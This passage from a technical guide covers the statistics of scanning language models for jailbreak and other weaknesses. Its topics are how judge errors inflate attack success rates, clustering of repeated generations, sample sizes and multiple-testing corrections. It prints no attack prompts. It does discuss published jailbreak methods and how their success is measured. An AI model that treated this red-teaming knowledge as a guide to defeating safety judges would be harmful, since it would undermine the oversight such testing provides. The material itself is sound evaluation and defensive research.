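The main danger is that the control is too easy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, points out that attacks that add strings of odd characters to a prompt may make the model invent text, which judges then mistake for harmful content. A control made of ordinary questions would not produce such text, so the measured false-positive rate would be too low. The chapter also warns that error rates may differ between models, because some write long refusals and others short ones. A control therefore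 has to use the same model and prompt formats as the scan, and a hand-labelled sample of real scan outputs is a useful check on it.

### Correcting an attack success rate

Once both error rates are available, a tester can estimate the real failure rate from the observed one. The calculation starts from the earlier formula for the expected hit rate, with the true rate in place of the tolerance:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

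Solving for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A pair with 13 hits in 200 outputs has an observed rate of 6.5%. If the detector has a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 90%, the corrected rate is (0.065 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.045 / 0.88, or 5.1%. The numerator removes the false hits, and the denominator compensates for the failures that the detector missed.

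The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one, because the error rates are estimates too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate in n outputs and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity, q₀, is estimated from m₀ labelled harmless answers, and the sensitivity, q₁, from m₁ labelled real failures. The three terms in square brackets are the uncertainty from the scan, the specificity and the sensitivity.

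Suppose the 98% and 90% each came from 100 labelled answers. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which includes small adjustments for limited samples, then runs from 0% to 10.4% for the pair with 13 hits, so the pair might have no weakness. With 1,000 labelled harmless answers and the same 100 failures, the interval is 1.8% to 10.3%, which excludes zero. Labelling more failures would have made little difference, because the sensitivity term is multiplied by θ², which is tiny when failures are rare. For this pair, their rule for dividing a fixed number of labels gives more than six harmless answers for each real failure.

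(These intervals treat the outputs as independent. When several answers come from one prompt, the tester can use a bootstrap that redraws whole prompts and also redraws the two error rates each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the same method to reviews grouped by scientific paper.)

The correction may give impossible results when there are few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. Chance can also produce a slightly negative rate. For example, a sound pair with two hits in 200 has a corrected rate of −1.1%, which a report would show as zero. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced the difference between two sets of answers from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points,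 but with only 48 labelled examples per set, the interval still included zero.

With this method, the labelled set does not need the same share of failures as the scan. A tester can measure a detector on equal numbers of failures and harmless answers, then apply the result to a scan in which failures are rare. Lee and colleagues explain that this works as long as the detector's error rate for each kind of answer is the same in the labelled set and the scan.

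That condition often fails when testers reuse error rates from another model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well a judge marked two models' answers to biology questions. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which was 0.53 for one model and 0.18 for the other. Dividing by 0.18 turns an error of one percentage point into an error of more than five. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying the judge's error rates on one model to both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

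The figures in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* allow a simple check for this problem. If a judge flags 37.9% of harmless responses and 83.6% of real violations as violations, the share it flags overall should lie between those two numbers. The benchmark reports a share of 18.65% under attack, which the correction turns into a true rate of −42%. Sampling error could hardly explain such a large gap. The error rates measured on the labelled set cannot hold for the whole benchmark, perhaps because the labelled responses were harder to judge, so they are unsuitable for correcting its results.

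### More data with the wrong null rate

The table uses the invented scan to show whether a larger scan or a stricter test can make up for a lack of good error rates. The tester always assumes a false-positive rate of 2%, while the true rate is 2%, 3% or 4%. The stricter test divides the 5% significance level by the number of pairs (the Bonferroni correction). Each cell gives the expected number of false findings among the 270 sound pairs.

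| Test, with 2% as the assumed rate | True rate 2% | True rate 3% | True rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 outputs per pair, 5% level (8 hits) | 13 | 69 | 148 |
| 200 outputs per pair, Bonferroni (14 hits) | 0.02 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 1,000 outputs per pair, 5% level (29 hits) | 9 | 162 | 263 |
| 1,000 outputs per pair, Bonferroni (39 hits) | 0.02 | 17 | 158 |

If the detector's true false-positive rate is 3%, collecting five times as much data more than doubles the number of false findings at the 5% level. Under Bonferroni correction, the number rises from about one to 17. The test is working correctly in all these cases, because it checks whether a pair's hit rate is above 2%, and the rate is 3%. A larger sample makes that difference easier to detect, but the extra hits come from the detector, not the model.

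Corrections for multiple testing have the same limitation, because they account for the number of tests but treat each p-value as valid. A detector that marks too many harmless answers makes the p-values too small in every pair it scores. Rerunning the flagged pairs with fresh answers does not help if the same detector scores them, because it will make the same kinds of mistakes.

The tester can instead build the uncertainty about the detector into the null hypothesis. Suppose a control scan of 1,000 harmless answers produces 20 hits. The estimated false-positive rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.2% to 3.1%. A cautious tester uses the upper end, 3.1%, as the null rate, which raises the number of hits needed at the 5% level from 8 to 11. If the true rate turns out to be 3%, the scan produces about 11 false findings, compared with 69 under the 8-hit rule. But the power falls from 95% to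 74%, as it did with a 1% tolerance.

A larger control sample recovers most of the lost power. With 200 hits in 10,000 harmless answers, the upper end of the interval for the false positive rate is 2.3%, the threshold is nine hits, and the power is 90%.

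## Choosing how many prompts and generations to run

The p-values for the invented scan treat the 200 outputs of each pair as independent. But those outputs are five answers to each of 40 prompts, and answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so the scan produces more false findings than the calculations predict.

### Where the randomness comes from

The first source of variation is the choice of prompts. The 40 prompts in a probe are a small selection of the prompts someone could have written to elicit the same failure, and a different 40 would give a different attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues call a statement about observed success rates descriptive because it only summarises what happened in a particular test. A claim about how the model handles prompts of that kind in general must also account for the choice of prompts.

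The second source is the model under test, which picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the detector is a language model with its own temperature, it is a third source, because it may mark an answer as a failure on one run and pass the same answer on the next.

A scan at temperature zero is still a sample. In theory, this setting makes a model give the same answer every time, but differences in hardware and in how a server groups requests can still change the output. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero. Haiku's answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time and Sonnet's 58.5% of the time, though many of the differences may be trivial rewordings that no detector would treat differently.

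### Asking the judge ten times

The main experiment by Monteuuis and colleagues measured how much the judge contributes. They ran four published jailbreaking methods against five openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The judges were two versions of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. Researchers usually count a jailbreak as successful after one harmful verdict. Monteuuis and colleagues also used a stricter count, which included only prompts that received ten harmful verdicts in a row.

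The stricter rule lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge tested. For one attack it fell from 96% to 80%, although the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. With the judge's temperature at zero, one verdict and ten gave identical results, so the drop came entirely from the judge's randomness. Raising that temperature from zero to 1.0 cut success rates by 15 to 54 points, and in the largest drop the share of prompts that passed all ten verdicts fell from 86% to 32%. The attacked model's temperature mattered less, moving results by at most 18 points in no consistent direction.

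Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single verdicts inflate the ASR. Their experiment shows that two studies with different judge settings are not comparable, but it doesn't show that the ten-verdict figure is closer to the truth. An answer that the judge marks as harmful 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row, so the ten-verdict rule rejects most such answers. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a judge accurate either, because the judge will repeat the same mistake in all ten verdicts.

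The size of the prompt set is also unclear. The main text refers to ten prompts, on which one changed result moves the rate by ten points, while an appendix gives confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts with five runs each. Nearly all the reported percentages are even numbers, as they would be with ten prompts and five runs each (50 results). For a success rate of 80%, the 95% interval is 79% to 81% with 5,000 independent results and 67% to 89% with 50. Five runs on the same ten prompts are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The direction of the effect is believable, because requiring more verdicts can only lower the count, but its exact size is not well established.

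Researchers running a scan should fix the judge's temperature, report it, and measure the false-positive rate at that temperature. If the judge reads each output once, the measured rate already includes the effect of random variation in its verdicts.

### Asking the model a hundred times

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) instead collected repeated answers to the same prompts. It used about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories on four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each model answered each prompt three times at temperature zero, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times at the same temperature.

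With three answers per prompt, the models had average safety scores between 0.77 and 0.99, where 1 is best. With 100, every model had fewer prompts without a failure, which was almost inevitable because a rare failure has more chances to appear. Failures still occurred at temperature zero. In a preliminary run on other prompts, Gemma failed on about 5.5% of answers at temperature zero and 7.6% at 1.0. GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at zero to 3% at 0.8, so a low temperature is not always safer.

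Broadwater's broadest definition of failure includes gibberish, which most readers would not call unsafe. GPT-OSS-20B failed on 7.8% of answers under that definition, and on 1.3% when only harmful content counted.

Broadwater found that the estimated failure rates stabilized after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. More answers make the estimates for these 90 prompts more precise but provide little information about how the model would do on other prompts, so this range is not a recommended sample size for a scan.

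### Why five generations are not five observations

Suppose a model fails on 5% of outputs in a test with 40 prompts. It might have a 5% chance of failing on each prompt, in which case five answers to one prompt are as informative as answers to five different prompts. Or it might fail every time on two of the prompts and never on the other 38. Then five answers to a prompt give no more information than one.

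Real models fall somewhere in between. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this by giving each harmful request its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Statisticians summarise how much the prompts differ with the intraclass correlation, ρ. For yes-or-no results it is

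ρ = variance of the prompts' own hit probabilities / [p(1 − p)]

where p is the average hit rate. It is 0 if every prompt has the same probability and 1 if each prompt either always produces a hit or never does. For a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, it equals 1/(α + β + 1).

The design effect then measures how much the repetition costs. With m generations per prompt,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

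and dividing the number of outputs by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outputs that would be equally informative. With five generations and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 200 outputs in the invented scan are then worth about 67.

The correlation varies widely between tasks. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), from the engineering blog of the job-search company Indeed, estimated values from about 0 to 0.9 on mathematics and biology exam questions. Those estimates are for right and wrong answers, so a scan needs its own estimate for hits.

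The number of false findings depends on whether the detector's mistakes cluster among answers to the same prompt. They often will, since a keyword detector that flags one refusal for repeating a forbidden word may flag all five. Suppose that, for each prompt, the detector has a 50% chance of treating all five answers alike, and that its mistakes are otherwise independent. The correlation is then 0.5 and the false-positive rate is still 2%, but about 15% of sound pairs reach eight hits instead of 4.9%, and the scan produces about 40 false findings instead of 13.

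A simple fix is to test as if there were only 67 outputs. At the 5% level, a test on 67 outputs requires four hits, which corresponds to 12 hits in the original 200. This controls false alarms again, but it reduces the power to detect a 5% failure rate from 95% to about 63%.

Control scans also need a correction for correlation between answers to the same prompt. If 1,000 harmless answers come from 200 prompts with five generations each, and that correlation is 0.5, they give about as much information as 333 independent answers. The interval around the detector's false-positive rate should then be about 1.7 times as wide as if all 1,000 were independent.

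### Bootstrap intervals: redrawing prompts or outputs

A bootstrap interval can account for clustering without a formula if it resamples whole prompts rather than individual outputs. With 40 prompts and five answers to each, this method, called the cluster bootstrap, repeatedly draws 40 prompts at random with replacement and keeps all five answers to each. This preserves the resemblance between answers to the same prompt, which is lost if the 200 outputs are pooled and resampled individually.

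Take a pair with 13 hits. Redrawing single outputs gives a 95% interval for the hit rate of 3.5% to 10%, regardless of which prompts the hits came from. Redrawing prompts gives different answers depending on how the hits are spread:

| How the 13 hits are spread | Redrawing outputs | Redrawing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One hit on each of 13 prompts | 3.5% to 10% | 3.5% to 9.5% |
| Five, five and three hits on three prompts | 3.5% to 10% | 0% to about 14.5% |

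In the second row, the whole result depends on three prompts. A random draw of 40 prompts misses all three 4.4% of the time, so the interval reaches zero.

A tester can quickly estimate the design effect from the same data by dividing the variance of the per-prompt hit rates by p(1 − p)/m, the variance expected if the outputs were independent. For the second row, the design effect is about 4.6, so the 200 outputs are equivalent to about 43 independent ones.

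Indeed tested the cluster bootstrap on simulated data with a true accuracy of 70%. With 200 inputs and five runs each, the 95% interval contained the true value in 95.2% of 2,000 trials. A version that also redraws the runs within each input contained it in 98.9%, but only because its intervals were about 30% wider than necessary. The simulated inputs had a correlation of only 0.025, so the test does not show how well the method works under heavy clustering.

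Another method in the comparison first reduced the five runs to their most common answer. Its intervals never contained the true value, because a majority of several runs is right more often than a single run. A majority vote would be worse in a safety scan, because it would usually count a prompt as safe even if it gets a harmful answer one time in five.

The documentation for garak does not specify whether its bootstrap redraws prompts or single outputs. Until a user has checked the code, the safer assumption is that it redraws outputs and that its intervals may be too narrow. The minimum sample of 30 gives little protection, because six prompts with five generations each are enough to reach it. garak saves every attempt in the run's report file, with the model's responses and their evaluation, so a user can group the outputs by prompt and run a cluster bootstrap separately.

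Bootstrapping doesn't work when there are no hits. Every resample of 200 clean outputs is also clean, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. If the outputs are independent, an exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the hit rate, with 95% confidence. The bootstrap is also unreliable with a handful of prompts, because it can only resample those prompts.

### What five outputs can prove

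Some probes have very few prompts, and a quick scan may send just one prompt five times. Against a detector that wrongly marks 2% of harmless outputs, the possible results are:

| Hits in five outputs | p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 0.0038 |
| 3 | 0.00008 |

With five generations, one hit gives a p-value of 0.096 and two hits give 0.0038, with no possible value in between. A test at the 5% level therefore has to require at least two hits, so its actual false-alarm rate is 0.4%. A report might show one hit in five as a 20% ASR, which sounds alarming but is not statistically significant.

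This extra strictness reduces the test's power. If a model's real failure rate is 5%, the test has a 3.6% chance of getting the two or more hits in five outputs needed to report the weakness. Even if the model fails on half its outputs, that chance is only 76%.

At the Bonferroni threshold for 300 pairs, which is 0.05/300 or 0.000167, a pair with five outputs needs at least three hits to be significant. A pair with only two outputs can't reach the threshold, because two hits out of two give a p-value of 0.0004. Testing a pair is pointless if its smallest possible p-value is above the threshold, and the tester can work this out before running the scan.

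All these figures assume independent outputs. If the detector makes the same mistake on every answer to a prompt, five hits out of five have a p-value of 0.02, the same as one hit out of one.

### How many outputs a test needs

The table gives the smallest number of independent outputs per pair that has at least an 80% chance of detecting a weakness. The calculation uses the exact binomial test and the invented scan's detector, which has a 2% false-positive rate and 90% sensitivity. The number of hits required for a finding is in brackets.

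| Real failure rate | Expected hit rate | Testing at 5% | Testing at 0.05/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.6% | 269 outputs (10 hits) | 810 outputs (33 hits) |
| 5% | 6.4% | 123 outputs (6 hits) | 350 outputs (19 hits) |
| 10% | 10.8% | 39 outputs (3 hits) | 115 outputs (10 hits) |

Rare failures take many outputs to detect. Halving the failure rate from 10% to 5% roughly triples the number needed, because the extra hits become harder to distinguish from the detector's mistakes. The threshold has a much smaller effect, since making it 300 times stricter also only roughly triples the number.

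Because the hit threshold moves in whole steps, a slightly larger sample can have less power. With 39 outputs, a pair needs three hits, and the chance of detecting a 10% failure rate is 81%. With 42 outputs, it needs four hits, and the chance drops to 68%. Testers should therefore calculate the power for the exact sample size they plan to use instead of rounding up.

These calculations have to come before the scan, because adding outputs until a pair becomes significant produces more false findings than the p-value implies.

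### Adding prompts or adding generations

When outputs cluster, the tester has to multiply the figures in the table by the design effect, because they are effective sample sizes. With five generations per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 5% failure rate at the 5% level takes 369 outputs, which requires 74 prompts. With one generation per prompt, it takes 123 outputs from 123 prompts.

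The next table compares several ways to spend the same budget, and two ways to spend five times as much.

| Prompts × generations | Outputs | Effective sample, ρ = 0.1 | Effective sample, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 × 2 | 200 | 182 | 133 |
| 40 × 5 | 200 | 143 | 67 |
| 20 × 10 | 200 | 105 | 36 |
| 40 × 25 | 1,000 | 294 | 77 |
| 200 × 5 | 1,000 | 714 | 333 |

If outputs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, raising the number of generations per prompt from five to 25 requires 800 more outputs per pair but adds only as much information as ten independent outputs. Using those 800 outputs for new prompts, with five generations each, adds as much as 266 independent outputs.

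Extra generations also cannot raise the effective sample size above the number of prompts divided by the correlation. For 40 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 80, so no number of generations would provide the 123 independent outputs that a 5% failure rate requires. The same formula limits Broadwater's design. If the correlation there were 0.5, going from three to 100 generations per prompt would raise the total from 270 outputs to 9,000, but the effective sample size only from 135 to 178.

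garak's soft cap of 256 prompts is generous by this standard. With five generations and a correlation of 0.5, it gives an effective sample of 427, enough to detect a 5% failure rate at the Bonferroni threshold. Detecting a 3% rate would take 810, beyond the ceiling of 512 for 256 prompts. A user would have to raise the cap, where the probe allows it.

Adding prompts helps only if they differ enough from the existing ones. Forty requests that differ by one word may fail together, much like 40 generations of the same request. In that case, the tester should treat each group of near-copies as a single cluster in both the design effect and the bootstrap.

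If writing a prompt costs much more than generating an answer, some repetition is worthwhile. The number of generations that gives the most information for a fixed budget is

m = √[(cost of a new prompt / cost of one generation) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a new prompt costs ten times as much as a generation, the best number of generations per prompt is about three when the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, and nine or ten when it is 0.1. The cost of a generation should include the judge's fee for reading it. As a starting point, Indeed suggests three or five runs per input, with a small pilot to see whether the repetition is worth its cost. The pilot needs at least two generations per prompt to estimate the correlation.

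Repeating prompts is the right choice for some claims. A regression test checks one known prompt, so variation between prompts doesn't matter, and each new answer counts as a full observation if the answers are independent. Estimates such as hit@25 also require repetition. For the more common question of whether a model fails too often on a kind of request, a scan with 200 outputs per pair would be better with 200 prompts run once each than with 40 prompts run five times each.

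## Applying Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg to a scan

Once a scan has a null hypothesis, a measured false-positive rate and enough outputs, the tester can compute a p-value for every probe-detector pair. The tester then has to decide how small a p-value must be for a pair to be reported. In the invented scan, reporting every pair with a p-value of 0.05 or less gives about 13 false findings, so the cutoff has to account for all 300 pairs. The Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg procedures do this using only the list of p-values, and they can be run in a spreadsheet.

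### How the procedures work

The Bonferroni correction limits the FWER, the chance of even one false finding.

1. Count the tests, m, and choose the highest acceptable FWER, α.
2. Report every pair whose p-value is at most α/m.

The proof takes two lines. If m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true, then

P(at least one false finding) ≤ sum of P(pᵢ ≤ α/m) over the m₀ true null hypotheses

≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α

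The first line is Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The second line follows from the definition of a p-value, which is α/m or less with probability at most α/m when the null hypothesis is true. Both lines hold even if the tests are dependent.

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, gives the same guarantee with a looser cutoff for every p-value except the smallest.

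1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and the i-th with α/(m − i + 1).
3. Stop at the first p-value above its cutoff, and report the pairs before it.

By Boole's inequality, all m₀ true null hypotheses have p-values above α/m₀ with probability at least 1 − α. If so, Holm's procedure makes no false findings. Only m − m₀ null hypotheses are false, so when the procedure reaches the first true null hypothesis, at least m₀ hypotheses remain and the cutoff is at most α/m₀. That hypothesis has a p-value above the cutoff, so the procedure stops without rejecting it.

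Holm's procedure never reports fewer pairs than Bonferroni's, and Holm argues that it should always replace Bonferroni's. In an example with ten tests, four have no effect, four have effects too large to miss and two have moderate effects. The probability of detecting both moderate effects is 0.439 with Bonferroni's procedure and 0.565 with Holm's. This improvement does not extend to confidence intervals. For all 300 intervals in a report to be right at once with 95% confidence, each still needs Bonferroni's level of 99.983%.

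Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the FDR, the expected share of false findings, instead.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and choose the highest acceptable FDR, q.
2. Give the i-th p-value the cutoff i × q/m.
3. Find the largest rank, k, whose p-value is at or below its cutoff.
4. Report the pairs ranked 1 to k, including any that missed their own cutoffs.

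For independent tests, this keeps the FDR at or below q × m₀/m, which is never more than q. The guarantee is weaker when tests are related, as they usually are in a scan. Benjamini and Hochberg also prove that the procedure picks the cutoff that reports the most pairs while keeping the estimated share of false findings at or below q. With a cutoff of t, chance alone produces at most m × t false findings on average, so if r pairs have p-values at or below t, the estimated share is m × t/r.

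All of these guarantees require valid p-values, which incorrect standard errors can undermine, as detector errors can. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for finding combinations of identities, such as gender and sexual orientation, that language models treat differently than each identity alone would predict. On synthetic datasets with no such effects, a regression method with a Bonferroni correction still made at least one false finding in every dataset when its standard errors assumed equal noise throughout. When the standard errors let the noise vary, the method made false findings in 3.3% of datasets.

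### Ten p-values by hand

Suppose a small scan of ten pairs gives the p-values below, and the limit is 5% for each procedure.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0031 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0094 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0270 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
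| 6 | 0.0290 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.0410 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.1200 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.3500 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.7400 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

The scan finds seven significant pairs without a correction, two with Bonferroni and three with Holm's procedure. Holm's procedure includes the third pair because its p-value of 0.0058 is below the third cutoff, and it stops at the fourth because 0.0094 is above the fourth cutoff.

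Benjamini-Hochberg gives six findings. The fifth p-value, 0.027, is above its own cutoff of 0.025, but it still counts because the sixth, 0.029, is below its cutoff of 0.030, and every smaller p-value is then included. Including the sixth finding lowers the estimated share of false findings. With a single cutoff of 0.027 for all ten tests, there are five findings and the estimate is 10 × 0.027/5, or 5.4%. With a cutoff of 0.029, there are six and the estimate is 10 × 0.029/6, or 4.8%.

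The choice of procedure can change which findings count as significant. Benjamini and Hochberg took 15 p-values from a trial that compared two drug treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial's published conclusion that one treatment substantially reduced deaths in hospital was based on an uncorrected p-value of 0.0095. Bonferroni's cutoff is 0.05/15, or 0.0033, which keeps three results, none of them about deaths. Benjamini-Hochberg also keeps the reduction in deaths, which has the fourth-smallest p-value, because its cutoff at that rank is 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.0133.

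### The invented scan

The next table shows the results of applying the procedures to the 300 pairs in the invented scan, assuming all outputs are independent. The counts are averages over many runs.

| Procedure, at 5% | Hits needed | Real findings (of 30) | False findings | Chance of at least one false finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8 | 28 | 13 | Almost 100% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 11 | 22 | 0.7 | 50% |
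| Holm | 14 | 12 | 0.02 | 1.6% |
| Bonferroni | 14 | 12 | 0.02 | 1.6% |

A result of 13 hits has a p-value of 0.000225, which just misses Bonferroni's cutoff of 0.000167. A result therefore needs 14 hits to pass, and because the p-value for 14 hits is only 0.00006, the FWER is 1.6% instead of 5%.

Holm's procedure offers no advantage over Bonferroni in this scan. Its p-value cutoff rises with each pair it reports, but it would have to report 79 pairs before it could report one with 13 hits, and the scan has only 30 real weaknesses.

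For Benjamini-Hochberg, a cutoff of 11 hits corresponds to a p-value of 0.0025, so chance would produce at most 0.76 false findings on average among 300 pairs. About 23 pairs have 11 hits or more, which gives an estimated false share of 3.3%. With a cutoff of 10 hits, the estimate is 2.2 out of 27, or 8.3%, which is over the limit. The cutoff can vary from run to run because it depends on the results, but it is 11 hits in more than 99% of runs.

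Benjamini and Hochberg saw a similar pattern in their simulations, where controlling the FDR instead of the FWER increased power much more than replacing Bonferroni with a better FWER procedure. In 32 tests, all of real effects of various sizes, Bonferroni detected 42% of the effects and their FDR procedure detected 65%. The advantage is smaller when real effects are rare.

### Matching the error rate to the decision

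Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the FWER when one wrong result is likely to make the whole conclusion wrong. A company is in that position when it tells a supplier "your model leaks credentials" or cancels a release because of a particular finding. With the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff, about half the runs of the invented scan would contain at least one false finding.

FDR is also a problem for such decisions because each pair's cutoff depends on the other pairs' results. In the invented scan, the real weaknesses lower the cutoff from 14 hits to 11, which raises a sound pair's chance of a false finding from 0.006% to 0.25%. A model that is vulnerable to prompt injection therefore becomes about 42 times as likely to get a false finding for leaking credentials. This increase is hard to justify if the credential test alone can block a release.

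For a model that is sound on every pair, the FDR equals the FWER, because every finding is false and the false share is zero if there are no findings and 100% otherwise. So if any finding delays the release, a scan that controls either rate at 5% will delay such a model at most 5% of the time.

Controlling the FDR suits a list of findings that people will check. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of screening chemicals as possible drugs, where researchers want many candidates but too many false leads would burden the next stage. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) also assigns Benjamini-Hochberg to screening, and it assigns Holm's procedure to confirming claims. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses Benjamini-Hochberg to select documents that deserve further investigation as possible training data.

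Madras and colleagues tested AI agents without such a limit, having them look for patterns in other models' behaviour and report whatever the agents judged to be real. Between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. Adding a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that uses e-values, another measure of evidence, brought the false share down to around the 10% target. With the same number of queries, the corrected methods also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. The stricter standard explains only part of that drop, because the corrected methods also used half their queries for testing and had only half left for searching.

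A report can also show both results. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives Benjamini-Hochberg results throughout and adds the Bonferroni cutoff for ten tests registered before scoring, so that readers can apply either. A report on the invented scan would then list about 23 findings and mark the 12 strongest.

### What an FDR of 5% means for one scan

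The false discovery proportion is the share of a single scan's findings that are false. *Control of generalized error rates in multiple testing* (2007) explains that FDR control limits only the average of this proportion over many scans. With the 11-hit cutoff, the FDR of the invented scan is about 3%. Half the runs have no false findings, about a third have one, and 15% have two or more, but someone reading one report cannot tell which kind of run it came from.

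No procedure that can report findings can limit the share of findings that are false in every scan, because, as Benjamini and Hochberg point out, even one finding makes that share 100% if all the null hypotheses are true. A reviewer can instead limit the chance of exceeding a certain number of false findings, which is a looser form of FWER control. In the invented scan, the 11-hit cutoff gives three or more false findings in 3% of runs.

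The average also hides differences between findings on the same list. About 13% of the pairs with exactly 11 hits are false, compared with about 0.13% of those with 14 or more. Describing each entry as "95% certain" would be wrong for both groups, so the report should show the hit count and p-value beside every finding.

### Which tests belong in the set

A correction for 300 tests is right only if the scan had 300 chances to produce a finding. The set of tests therefore includes every pair that would have been reported if its p-value had been small enough, including all the clean ones. Each extended detector applied to the same outputs adds a test. Failures that count as findings once a person has verified one case can stay outside the set, because chance cannot produce them.

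*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that testers who choose a metric, cutoff or subset after looking at the data have in effect run many more tests than they report. It recommends fixing these choices in advance and reporting every configuration, including the unfavourable ones.

Splitting the set weakens the guarantee. Suppose a tester applies Bonferroni separately to each of the 30 families of ten pairs in the invented scan. The cutoff is then 0.005, and a pair needs 11 hits instead of 14. The FWER within each family is below 5%, but the chance of at least one false finding in the whole report rises from 1.6% to 50%. The split is legitimate if each family goes to a different team that makes its own decision, and if the tester states in the report that the 5% applies to each family.

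Dropping pairs after seeing the results is worse. If the tester deletes every pair with fewer than five hits as "obviously fine", about 130 pairs remain. The Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff is then ten hits, and the FDR is about 7.5% instead of the intended 5%. If the tester keeps only pairs with p-values of 0.05 or less, the correction has no effect. The largest remaining p-value is below 0.05, so the procedure reports all 42 pairs, including the 13 false ones.

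Testers can leave out pairs for reasons unrelated to the results. Rahul and colleagues tested only the 738 combinations with at least 50 simulated people and excluded 47 smaller ones. Testers running a scan could likewise exclude pairs with too few outputs to reach the cutoff. Both decisions depend on sample sizes, which testers know beforehand.

The size of the set affects the procedures differently. If a company scans four similar models and publishes one joint report, the set has 1,200 pairs. The Bonferroni cutoff rises to 15 hits, which is enough to detect nine of each model's 30 weaknesses. The Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff stays at 11 hits because the number of findings grows along with the number of tests. But it also depends on which other pairs are in the set. If 100 pairs already known to fail were added to the original 300, the cutoff would drop to ten hits and false findings among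 the original 300 would triple, even though the share of false findings in the full list would stay below 2%.

### The case against correcting

Some statisticians recommend no correction. Benjamini and Hochberg cite an example from 1990, and *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* describes the criticism that controlling the FWER in very large studies causes too many missed effects. The argument is stronger in security, where a false alarm may take an engineer an afternoon to check but a missed vulnerability may affect every user of the model. In the invented scan, Bonferroni misses 18 of the 30 weaknesses, while uncorrected testing misses fewer than two.

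The table gives the total cost of errors at several cutoffs, counting each false finding as one unit.

| Hits needed | Missed weaknesses | False findings | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.8 | 29.3 | 30 | 37 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 13.3 | 15 | 30 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 8 | 36 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 7 | 53 |
| 11 | 7.8 | 0.7 | 9 | 79 |
| 14 | 17.9 | 0.02 | 18 | 179 |

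If a missed weakness is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the uncorrected cutoff of eight hits is the best of these. So the objection is right that a 5% limit on either error rate can be far too strict.

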